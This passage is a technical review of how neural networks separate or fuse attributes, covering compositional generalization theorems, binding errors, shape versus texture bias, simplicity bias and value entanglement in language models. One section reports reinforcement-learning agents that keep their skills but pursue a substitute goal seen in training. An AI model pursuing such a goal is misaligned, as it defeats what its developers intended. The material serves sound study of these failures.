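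Schott and colleagues also tested a readout that received the true attributes instead of a picture. It scored above 99% on every split, including extrapolation. This readout only had to copy the attributes, whereas Montero and colleagues' decoder, which was also given the true attributes, failed because it had to turn them into a picture. A perfectly disentangled representation of the new pictures would therefore be enough to name their attributes, but none of the methods reliably produced one.

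### Values outside the trained range

A blue cube can be a new combination of familiar values, but a cube larger than any in training has a size that is itself new. Separating size from colour lets a model reuse what it learned about each, but does not give it a way to represent a size it has never encountered. Montero and colleagues therefore do not count extrapolation to new values as recombination.

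On 3D Shapes, models that handled nearly all the new combinations could still do badly on values outside the training range. Schott and colleagues found that the models usually reported a value closer to the training average than the true value was. If the training sizes averaged 3 and the largest was 5, a model might report an object of size 7 as size 5. When only one attribute was outside its range, the models generally still reported the others accurately, so in this respect they kept the attributes separate.

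New combinations can be harder than new values, though. On dSprites, the ordinary network did better on values beyond the trained range than on new combinations. The difficulty also depends on how much data the researchers leave out and which attributes they choose.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and tests new patterns of familiar operations separately from puzzles with more numbers than those in training. After training, the model improved on longer, five-number puzzles. Doing well on longer puzzles doesn't show whether a model can handle unfamiliar patterns of the same length, so each ability needs its own test.

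### Newer attempts

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) offers an explanation for why a decoder can fail on new combinations even when its inputs are perfectly separate. The decoder's later layers mix the attributes again and memorize the training examples, so the network overlays memorized pictures instead of combining the attributes. The network learned rules that worked for new combinations when it was forced to turn each attribute into a pattern in the picture's own space, either through its design or through a specially chosen set of training pictures.

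*Independent Density Estimation* (2025) also shows that a model has to use the separation between attributes. The models received a disentangled vector in place of each picture and had to choose the vector that matched a description. A method designed for the purpose was right on all the unseen combinations from two simulated environments, while a small CLIP-type model was right only 68.8% of the time in one environment and 57.9% in the other.

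Separating attributes can help even when the separation is imperfect. *FlowComposer* (2026) tests systems that recognize unseen pairings of an attribute and an object. Removing the component that separated the two clearly lowered performance on all the datasets. Even with that component, the part of the system meant for attributes could predict the object far better than chance, and the part meant for objects could predict the attribute. On some datasets, the component also removed useful information. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) reports better answers to questions about new combinations, but its method combines disentanglement with another technique, so separation may not account for all the improvement.

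Other researchers tried separating objects instead of attributes. Slot Attention represents each object in a picture with its own vector. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests it on combinations of shape with colour or angle that were left out of training. With a new training dataset, the model could even redraw shapes that were absent from training. But *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes interacting attributes as the hard case, where highly disentangled models can fail.

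### What reliable transfer requires

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approached the problem from the other direction. Instead of asking whether a certain kind of representation helps, they assumed that a model handles new combinations and worked out what its representations must be like. They consider a fixed encoder and a set of linear readouts, one for each attribute, which researchers train on only some combinations. They set three requirements:

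- **Divisibility.** For every combination of values, some region of the representation space must produce the right set of answers from the readouts.
- **Transferability.** Readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations must classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability already implies divisibility. Stability is the most demanding requirement, because it concerns the readouts' confidence as well as their answers.

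The main theorem covers *k* attributes with two values each, which makes 2^*k* combinations. The training set can contain either any 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single attribute. With ten attributes, the second kind of set has 11 of the 1,024 combinations. If a model meets the three requirements for either kind of set, its representation must be a sum of one part per attribute. The difference between an attribute's two values must also be at right angles to that of every other attribute.

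Two attributes, size and brightness, are enough to show how the proof works. The vectors **sd**, **ld**, **sb** and **lb** represent a small dark, large dark, small bright and large bright object. There are four permitted training sets, each containing three of these objects.

When a boundary can separate two groups perfectly, gradient descent with the usual classification loss approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side. For size, this boundary lies halfway along the shortest line between the small and large groups. Let **u** be the vector along this line, from small to large. The readout's scale is arbitrary, so let the nearest points in the large and small groups score 1 and −1, respectively.

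In any set of three of the objects, one size has only one example. That example is the only point in its group and therefore the nearest, so it scores exactly 1 or −1. Each of the four objects is the only example of its size in one of the four sets. Stability requires the same readout for all four sets, so both large objects must score 1 and both small objects −1. By the same reasoning, the brightness readout must give both bright objects 1 and both dark objects −1.

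Now leave out the large bright object. The shortest line runs to **ld** from some point between **sd** and **sb**, so for some *λ* between 0 and 1,

**u** = **ld** − [*λ***sd** + (1 − *λ*)**sb**]

Along this line, the brightness score changes by −2(1 − *λ*), so it cannot rise. If the small bright object is missing instead, the line runs from **sd** to some point between **ld** and **lb**:

**u** = [*γ***ld** + (1 − *γ*)**lb**] − **sd**

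This time the brightness score changes by 2(1 − *γ*), so it cannot fall. But the size readout, which determines **u**, is the same in both cases, so **u** must be the same too. The score therefore cannot change, which means *λ* = *γ* = 1 and **u** = **ld** − **sd**. The other two training sets similarly give **u** = **lb** − **sb**. Making an object large thus adds the same vector whether it is dark or bright, so the representation is a sum of a size part and a brightness part. The two parts vary at right angles because moving along **u** does not change the brightness score.

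Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. If the representation is such a sum, with differences in separate attributes at right angles, gradient descent finds the same correct readout from every permitted training set. By Pythagoras's theorem, any difference in brightness lengthens the line between a small and a large object. The shortest line therefore joins two objects that differ only in size, and every permitted training set contains such a pair.

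Representing an object as the sum of its attribute directions does not guarantee that a readout will handle new combinations. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, size had the direction (1, 0) and brightness (0.6, 0.8). If the small dark object is at (0, 0), the large dark one is at (1, 0), the small bright one at (0.6, 0.8) and the large bright one at (1.6, 0.8). A readout for size trained without the large bright object still classifies that object correctly. But if the small bright object is left out instead, the boundary with the widest gap puts everything with a first coordinate above 0.5 in the large group. This misclassifies the small bright object, whose first coordinate is 0.6. A correct linear readout exists, but gradient descent does not find it from these three examples.

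### Directions and units

The theorem requires perpendicular directions, not a separate unit for each attribute. A pair of mixed units such as (*s* + *b*)/√2 and (*s* − *b*)/√2 meets this requirement, but its disentanglement score is 0 because each unit depends equally on both attributes. This may be one reason disentanglement scores predict success on new combinations so imperfectly. The result of Locatello and colleagues is also less of an obstacle than it might seem, since researchers who have labels can read an attribute from mixed units without finding a separate unit for it.

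The theorem applies only to attributes with two values, linear readouts and an encoder that stays the same when researchers retrain the readouts. In practice, developers train the encoder too, usually once and on one set of data. The theorem also requires the readouts to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they are trained on. Uselis and colleagues show that without this requirement, linear readouts can classify every combination correctly even if the representation is not a sum of separate parts for each attribute. A model that usually handles new combinations, or has a nonlinear readout, need not have this structure either.

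### How close are existing models?

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely 28 image encoders met these conditions. The encoders included CLIP and SigLIP models, which learn from pictures with captions, and DINO models, which learn from pictures alone. The test pictures came from dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, which contains computer-generated animals that vary in background, size and surface texture.

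To estimate the part of a representation that encodes a value such as "large", the researchers averaged the vectors of all pictures with that value and subtracted the overall average. They then rebuilt each picture's vector as a sum of such parts. The factorization score is the share of variation that these sums explain, so it is 1 when the sums match the vectors exactly. Before calculating it, they kept only the directions that the attribute readouts used and rescaled the space so that no direction dominated. In one artificial example, a representation with no information about one of its two attributes scored 0.99 without rescaling and 0.56 with it.

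The trained models scored 0.4 to 0.6 across the datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. Their representations are therefore partly factorized, but much of the variation depends on particular combinations or on something else.

The parts for different attributes were also closer to perpendicular than in the random network. The cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions, had an average size of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network. This is still more overlap than chance would produce. In a space of 768 dimensions, which is typical for these models, the cosine between two random directions has an average size of about 0.03.

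The researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. On all three datasets, models with higher factorization scores tended to be more accurate, though the relationship flattened when accuracy was near 100%. The same pattern appeared when they used CLIP's own text descriptions as readouts. Uselis and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which CLIP models with more disentangled representations were better at recognizing unusual pairings of attributes and objects.

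These correlations do not show that factorization causes the better performance. Better training may improve both. The two measures are also linked, because the factorization score depends on directions that come from trained readouts. An experiment that changed how factorized a model was while keeping its training data and size the same would provide stronger evidence.

### Which colour belongs to which shape?

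A pure sum has a cost when a picture contains more than one object. Let red be 1 and blue −1 on a colour axis, and let square be 1 and circle −1 on a shape axis. If a model represents a scene by adding up its objects, then

red square + blue circle = (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0)

blue square + red circle = (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0)

The two scenes have the same representation, so no readout can tell them apart. Giving each colour and shape its own axis would not help, because both scenes contain one red thing, one blue thing, one square and one circle. Working out which attributes belong to the same object is called the binding problem. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which describes each picture by a single list of attributes, does not cover this problem.

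One solution is to give each object a third number, the product of its colour and shape values. The first scene then becomes (0, 0, 2) and the second (0, 0, −2). *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* uses a more general form of this idea, in which the model multiplies each object's vector by itself and then adds the results.

But the product is not part of a sum of separate attributes, so it can interfere with new combinations. Suppose a colour readout learns from single red squares, red circles and blue squares, and then has to classify a blue circle. With the product included at full strength, the boundary with the widest gap puts the blue circle on the red side. If the model multiplies the product by 0.5, the readout classifies the blue circle correctly, and the two scenes still have different representations. In this example, any multiplier below about 0.71 works. A model can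 therefore represent pairings and still handle new ones, but noise can hide a weaker product more easily.

Another solution is to tie each attribute to a location instead of to another attribute. "Red on the left" and "square on the left" then belong together because they share a location, so a new pairing of colour and shape needs no new representation. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found something like this in vision-language models, which use spatial labels that do not depend on what the objects are. They traced the models' binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

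People make similar errors. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes Anne Treisman's theory that people bind attributes by attending to one location at a time. Without that attention, someone shown a red circle and a blue square may see a blue circle and a red square. Separating colour from shape helps people ignore one while judging the other, but it also makes it possible to pair them incorrectly.

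Only some wrong answers about a scene come from binding errors. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts an error as misbinding only if the model gives one object an attribute or position that belongs to another object of the same kind. If a man in a green coat stands next to a man in a red one, calling the green coat red would count, but calling it purple would not.

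Evidence about CLIP also depends on the test. Several studies found that CLIP treats a scene as an unordered collection of attributes, but *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that they relied mainly on linear probes. Uselis and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP does bind attributes within a single type of input. Information about which attributes belong together may therefore be present in CLIP's representation of a picture but lost when the model compares the picture with a caption.

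*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) links binding errors directly to representing attributes separately. When the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B searches for an object among others that share some of its attributes, their representations partly overlap with the target's. This overlap interferes with the model's attention and leads to errors. A separate code for each combination would prevent the interference, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 codes instead of 20, and a combination that never appeared in training would have no learned code.

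## What does a concept follow when attributes that went together come apart?

If every honest reply in a model's training data is polite and every dishonest one is rude, the data do not determine how the model will judge a reply that is honest but rude. The model's judgment depends partly on which attribute is easier for it to use. How developers can correct a wrong judgment depends on whether the model encodes honesty and politeness separately.

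### Honest but rude

Let honesty *h* be 1 for an honest reply and −1 for a dishonest one, and let politeness *p* be 1 for a polite reply and −1 for a rude one. Suppose a model represents each reply as (*h*, 3*p*). Each attribute has its own axis, but the model encodes politeness three times as strongly. Developers then train a linear readout for honesty only on honest, polite replies at (1, 3) and dishonest, rude replies at (−1, −3).

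As in the proof by Uselis and colleagues, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side. This boundary is at right angles to the line joining the two points, so the readout's weights are proportional to (1, 3):

score = *h* + 3 × 3*p* = *h* + 9*p*

An honest but rude reply scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the readout classifies it as dishonest. It classifies insincere praise, which scores 8, as honest.

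Now the developers add two counterexamples, an honest, rude reply at (1, −3) and a dishonest, polite one at (−1, 3). The boundary with the widest gap becomes parallel to the politeness axis, so the weights are proportional to (1, 0) and the score is *h*. Either counterexample alone would have produced this result. The representation did not have to change.

If the model instead fuses the attributes into the single number *h* + 3*p*, the same counterexamples do not help.

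| Reply | Score before counterexamples | Score after | Fused value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, polite | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Honest, rude | −8 | 1 | −2 |
| Dishonest, polite | 8 | −1 | 2 |
| Dishonest, rude | −10 | −1 | −4 |

No single cut-off on the fused value separates honest replies from dishonest ones, and the best one classifies three of the four correctly. A readout with several cut-offs could classify all four, but only because each attribute has just two levels. On a finer scale, a reply with *h* = 1 and *p* = 0 has the same fused value as one with *h* = −0.5 and *p* = 0.5, so no readout of that value could distinguish them. Developers can correct the readout with better data if a model encodes correlated attributes separately, but they have to change the representation if the model fuses them.

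Even with separate attributes, the correction can be slow when counterexamples are rare. If they make up a share *ε* of the data, half honest and rude and half dishonest and polite, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to (1, 3(1 − 2*ε*)). The honest, rude reply then scores 1 − 9(1 − 2*ε*), which is positive only if *ε* is above 44%. With enough further training, a single counterexample is enough to make this score positive, but developers may stop training before then.

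### Rules and remembered examples

A learner might also misjudge the honest, rude reply because it compares the reply with remembered examples instead of looking for a rule. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test that separates this tendency, called exemplar bias, from a preference for certain attributes, called feature-level bias. The learner sees objects with the made-up names "dax" and "fep" in one of three conditions, then names a green circle. The names depend on colour, so the correct answer is "dax".

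| Condition | Examples of "dax" | Examples of "fep" |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which attribute the learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, circles are new and only colour is any help. The partial-exposure condition adds a purple circle. A learner that uses the simplest rule still goes by colour, since feps now come in both shapes. A learner that compares examples on every attribute is torn, because the green circle matches the dax in colour and one of the feps in shape. The two measures are:

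Feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

Exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Dasgupta and colleagues note that people typically follow the rule in the partial-exposure condition. But colour and shape are separable, and people might well behave more like exemplar learners with an integral pair such as saturation and brightness.

The researchers first tried the test on points in a plane. A linear classifier showed no exemplar bias, and a method that classifies points by their similarity to the training examples showed a lot. Neural networks fell in between, and wider networks showed more bias than narrow ones.

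They then trained a small language network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant attribute was whether the review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds. In the cue-conflict condition, the network's accuracy on the new combination was 19.7%, so it mostly relied on the word rather than the sentiment. Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition, where the word never appeared in training, but 30.1% with partial exposure, where it appeared in half the reviews of one kind and none of the other.

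Image networks trained on photographs of celebrities also showed exemplar bias, whatever the size of the network, even for pairs of attributes that were about equally easy to learn. Because of this bias, removing training data could improve the results. When the training photographs contained no blond men, a network recognized blond men as men 60% of the time. When the researchers also removed blond women, the figure rose to 75%, because the network no longer associated blond hair with women.

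These failures seem to depend mainly on whether the fourth combination of attributes occurs at all, and correlation alone does not explain them. Partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58 between the two attributes, but when the researchers produced the same correlation with a mix that included all four combinations, the drop in accuracy disappeared. Similarly, Dorrell and colleagues found that extreme combinations affect whether attributes get their own neurons more than correlation does.

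An exemplar learner could therefore fail the honesty test even if it encoded the attributes separately. Suppose it has seen every kind of reply except the honest, rude one. That reply is 2 away from the dishonest, rude example but 6 away from the honest, polite one. With city-block distance and similarity that falls as exp(−*d*), the generalized context model gives the reply a 2% chance of being honest. The linear readout would classify it correctly after the same three examples.

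### Do transformers follow rules?

The answer depends on where a transformer gets its examples. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the partial-exposure test to small transformers trained on artificial data (*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, 2022). When the transformers learned the examples during training, and so stored them in their weights, they followed the rule completely. When they got the examples in the prompt, they were equally likely to give either name, as an exemplar learner would.

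The researchers also gave prompts with colour words, shape words and made-up names to language models trained on ordinary text. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, partly followed the rule. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters followed it progressively less, and the smallest behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner. When colour and shape were equally informative, the largest model preferred colour, whereas people usually extend object names by shape.

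Training the small transformers on problems that required rules made them follow rules from the prompt, but increasing their size alone did not. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains enough rule-like patterns to have a similar effect on large models. In the artificial experiments, each attribute had its own half of the input vector, so the transformers never had to separate the attributes themselves. The language models date from 2022, and newer ones may follow rules from a prompt more consistently.

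### Shape or texture?

A cat's shape and the texture of its fur almost always go together. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated them by combining the shape from one picture with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained to recognize objects using the ImageNet collection of photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the network ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for the three other networks.

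These networks may have had little need for shape to classify ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide, too small to show the outline of most objects. The correct label was still among its top five predictions 70% of the time.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the test measured texture at all. The "texture" also carried colours and bits of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how far accuracy fell.

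| | Texture smoothed away | Picture cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled | Cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The finer shuffle, which mainly breaks up local shape such as the outline of an ear, did by far the most damage. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. But shuffling a picture into 36 pieces may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing it does.

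Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They used a fixed set of image measurements to estimate how much each change to the images reduced the differences between categories, then compared changes with similar effects. All five CNNs they tested then lost more accuracy from the removal of texture than from the removal of shape. However, Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smoother distortion, so the matching may not account for the whole reversal. They also removed texture by blurring, which weakens edges too.

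*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, using new pictures that show shape or texture as purely as possible. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Kim and colleagues also point out that a ratio doesn't measure how well a network uses either attribute. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. But the new pictures no longer put shape and texture in conflict, so they measure how well a network recognizes each attribute, not which one it follows when the two conflict.

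The attributes a network relies on in ordinary pictures can differ from the one it follows when they conflict. The honesty readout with weights (1, 3) uses both attributes, but politeness determines the result whenever they disagree. Following texture also doesn't show that a network fuses it with shape. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that shape information can survive in a network's intermediate layers even when its answer follows texture.

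### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The same ambiguity can affect what a system tries to do. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. If something else always accompanies the reward during training, the agent may learn to pursue that instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in simple video games.

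| Goal | Training | Test | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, often missing the coin |
| Reach some cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

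The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes, so they had kept their skills but applied them to the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a narrower explanation for the yellow gem result than a general preference for colour over shape. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The agents received each image as separate amounts of red, green and blue, in which yellow is a mixture of red and green. Most agents trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

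Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the yellow line by its red component and others by its green. Against a plain black background, about half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one. This preference explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the mazes they saw. They used a slightly different attribute from the one the researchers named, as did the Othello network that encoded "my stone" instead of "black stone".

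The original maze test also had a flaw known from Garner's task, because one attribute was harder to see than the other. When the game shrank its pictures for the agent, lines vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed this, their first agent still chose the gem.

### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, and sometimes they learn only the simple ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues define an attribute's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the examples by that attribute alone. In some of their data, the simplest attribute needed only one straight piece, while the others needed several.

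They also made pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. After training, swapping the digits at random reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while swapping the photographs made essentially no difference, so the networks had learned to use the digits and ignore the vehicles.

This is more extreme than the honesty example, in which the readout gave honesty a small weight. A boundary with the widest possible gap would have used both attributes here too, but the networks did not learn it. They relied on the simplest attribute even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and the more complex ones could give 100%. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples solved the problem. Shah and colleagues built their data so that the attributes had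 a clear order of simplicity, but nobody has a comparable measure of simplicity for attributes such as honesty and politeness.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a learner gives up a simple attribute for a more complex one. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels in the training data. For *N* examples,

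total length = length of the rule + *N* × average cost of correcting its predictions

A complex rule takes more bits to describe but may need fewer corrections, so its total description can become the shorter one once *N* is large enough. Suppose a rule based on politeness takes 100 bits and one based on honesty takes 1,000. If the politeness rule is wrong for 10% of replies, correcting it takes about 0.47 bits per reply. The honesty rule needs no corrections, so its total description becomes shorter after 900 / 0.47, or about 1,900 replies. If the politeness rule is wrong for only 1% of replies, that takes about 11,000 replies. If it is never wrong, its description stays shorter however much data the learner has.

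Marty and colleagues tested the theory with networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. More data could also do harm when the pictures contained small watermarks that improved the predictions but took many examples to memorize. With further data, the networks relied less on shape and more on the watermarks.

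*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proposes that training a network until its error is very small may strengthen simplicity bias and make the network harder to adapt to new tasks. If so, developers should include counterexamples from the start instead of adding them later.

### Training on cases that separate the attributes

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, up from 22%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, though not blurring.

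The network transferred what it learned much better from repainted pictures to ordinary ones than the other way around. After training on ordinary pictures, it had the right answer among its top five guesses for only 16% of repainted ones. After training on repainted pictures, it did so for 83% of ordinary ones. But with a single guess, the network trained on repainted pictures was right on only 60% of ordinary ones, compared with 76% after normal training. Training on both sets and then briefly on ordinary pictures raised this to 77%.

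A network may need very few examples to learn which attribute a name depends on, if the other attributes vary. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, copied a study in which toddlers learned four names that depended only on an object's shape, while its colour and material varied. The toddlers then went by shape when they learned other names. Feinman and Lake trained a small network on three examples of each of four categories, then showed it a new object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The network's internal activity for the new object was most similar to its activity for the object with the same shape 80% of the time, compared with about 35% before training.

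That network received each attribute through separate inputs, but a network that worked from pictures reached 75% with six examples of each of eight categories. When the names depended on colour instead, networks learned to go by colour from less data. Feinman and Lake measured similarity inside the network, so their results show that training changed its representation as well as its answers.

Such data can therefore help even if a network starts by fusing two attributes, as long as training updates the layers that fuse them. If the fused value is *ah* + *bp*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, training on either the honest, rude reply or the dishonest, polite one pushes *a* up and *b* down. If developers keep these layers fixed, retraining the readout cannot separate the attributes.

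The share of separating cases an agent needs varies from task to task. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved their agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that agents needed about 10% in two other games and 1% in a third. They also proved that too small a share may have no effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

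Their solution is to train more on levels with high regret, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. If an agent always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't. The method therefore picks out the levels that separate the two goals, without anyone having to know which wrong goal the agent has learned. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, this worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. It could fail when such levels were rarer still, or when the method misjudged the best possible score, which led one version to do worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

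Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels that separate the goals. A correct reward is easy to arrange when the goal is cheese in a maze, but harder when the goal is honesty. If people rating a model's replies mark down honest ones for being rude, they mislabel the cases from which the model could learn to tell honesty from politeness.

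## Do language models keep different kinds of good apart?

Someone who marks down an honest reply because it is rude lets one kind of good affect their judgement of another. Other kinds are easier to keep apart. Few people would fault a witness's perfect grammar because the crime being described is terrible. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models also keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. Many models rated correct sentences as less grammatical when they described something morally wrong, and rated objects as less valuable when they appeared in a story about harm. Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement.

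### Crossing morality with grammar and price

The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very wrong to very virtuous. For one test, they wrote four versions of each, from correct to badly ungrammatical, which made 68 sentences. One version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". For another test, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object at one of four price levels, such as the watch on a nurse's wrist. Morality was therefore nearly unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second.

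One group of 67 people rated the morality of the sentences in the first set from −10 to 10, and another group of 67 rated their grammar. Each sentence received 41 ratings of each kind, and its average morality and grammar ratings correlated at only 0.05 across the set. The models also rated one attribute at a time, with ten sentences in each prompt. Their morality and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46 for the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, 0.39 for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B.

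Morality distorted the grammar ratings, but grammar did not distort the moral ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.06 with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.45 with their moral ratings. People gave a grammar score of 8.22 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, but the model gave it −3.77. Psychologists have found similar asymmetries in perception. For example, the pitch of a syllable interferes with judgements of its consonant, but the consonant does not interfere with judgements of pitch.

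Price ratings showed the same asymmetry, often more strongly. The table gives correlations for some of the models.

| Model | Weights | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and actual prices | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Open | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
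| Qwen3 32B | Open | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Open | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Cho and colleagues report that closed models did not mix morality into grammar, but their full results include an exception, GPT-3.5. Open models varied widely, and GPT-OSS 20B and Kimi K2.5 kept both pairs apart about as well as the best closed models. The amount of mixing was almost unrelated to parameter count, but models from the same family tended to behave alike, so the researchers suspect that training matters more than size. The strongest models they tested made neither error, and newer ones probably would not on these sentences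 either.

### Other explanations

Perhaps the models were reacting to rarity, since wrong acts and bad grammar may both be unusual in ordinary text. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5 7B by choosing sentences that were about equally predictable at every level of grammar. The correlation between the model's moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

Another possible explanation is pleasantness, since virtuous acts are usually pleasant to read about. To test this, the researchers wrote morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant things, such as a hot bath and a dead rat. Pleasantness was reliably related to grammar ratings in only one of the 11 models that had mixed morality into grammar, but it was related to price ratings in eight of the 19 that had mixed morality into price. In three of those eight, including Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 nano, pleasantness was more strongly related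 to price than morality was.

The researchers then tried to separate morality from pleasantness within the same sentence. In one example, a trader sells out by noon and keeps an old man's overpayment. Qwen2.5 7B's moral and price ratings for the new sentences still correlated at 0.46 after a statistical adjustment for pleasantness, which suggests that morality has an effect of its own. However, morality and pleasantness remained correlated at 0.67 in these sentences, based on ratings by Claude Opus 4.8, not by people. For price, at least some of the entanglement therefore seems to involve a broader contrast between pleasant and unpleasant things.

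The wording of the question also mattered. The researchers changed the prompt in three ways and retested the models that had mixed the attributes.

| Addition to the prompt | Models still mixing morality into grammar | Models still mixing morality into price |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the attribute | 6 of 11 | 5 of 19 |
| Examples with ratings | 10 of 11 | 16 of 19 |
| Request to reason step by step | 0 of 11 | 4 of 19 |

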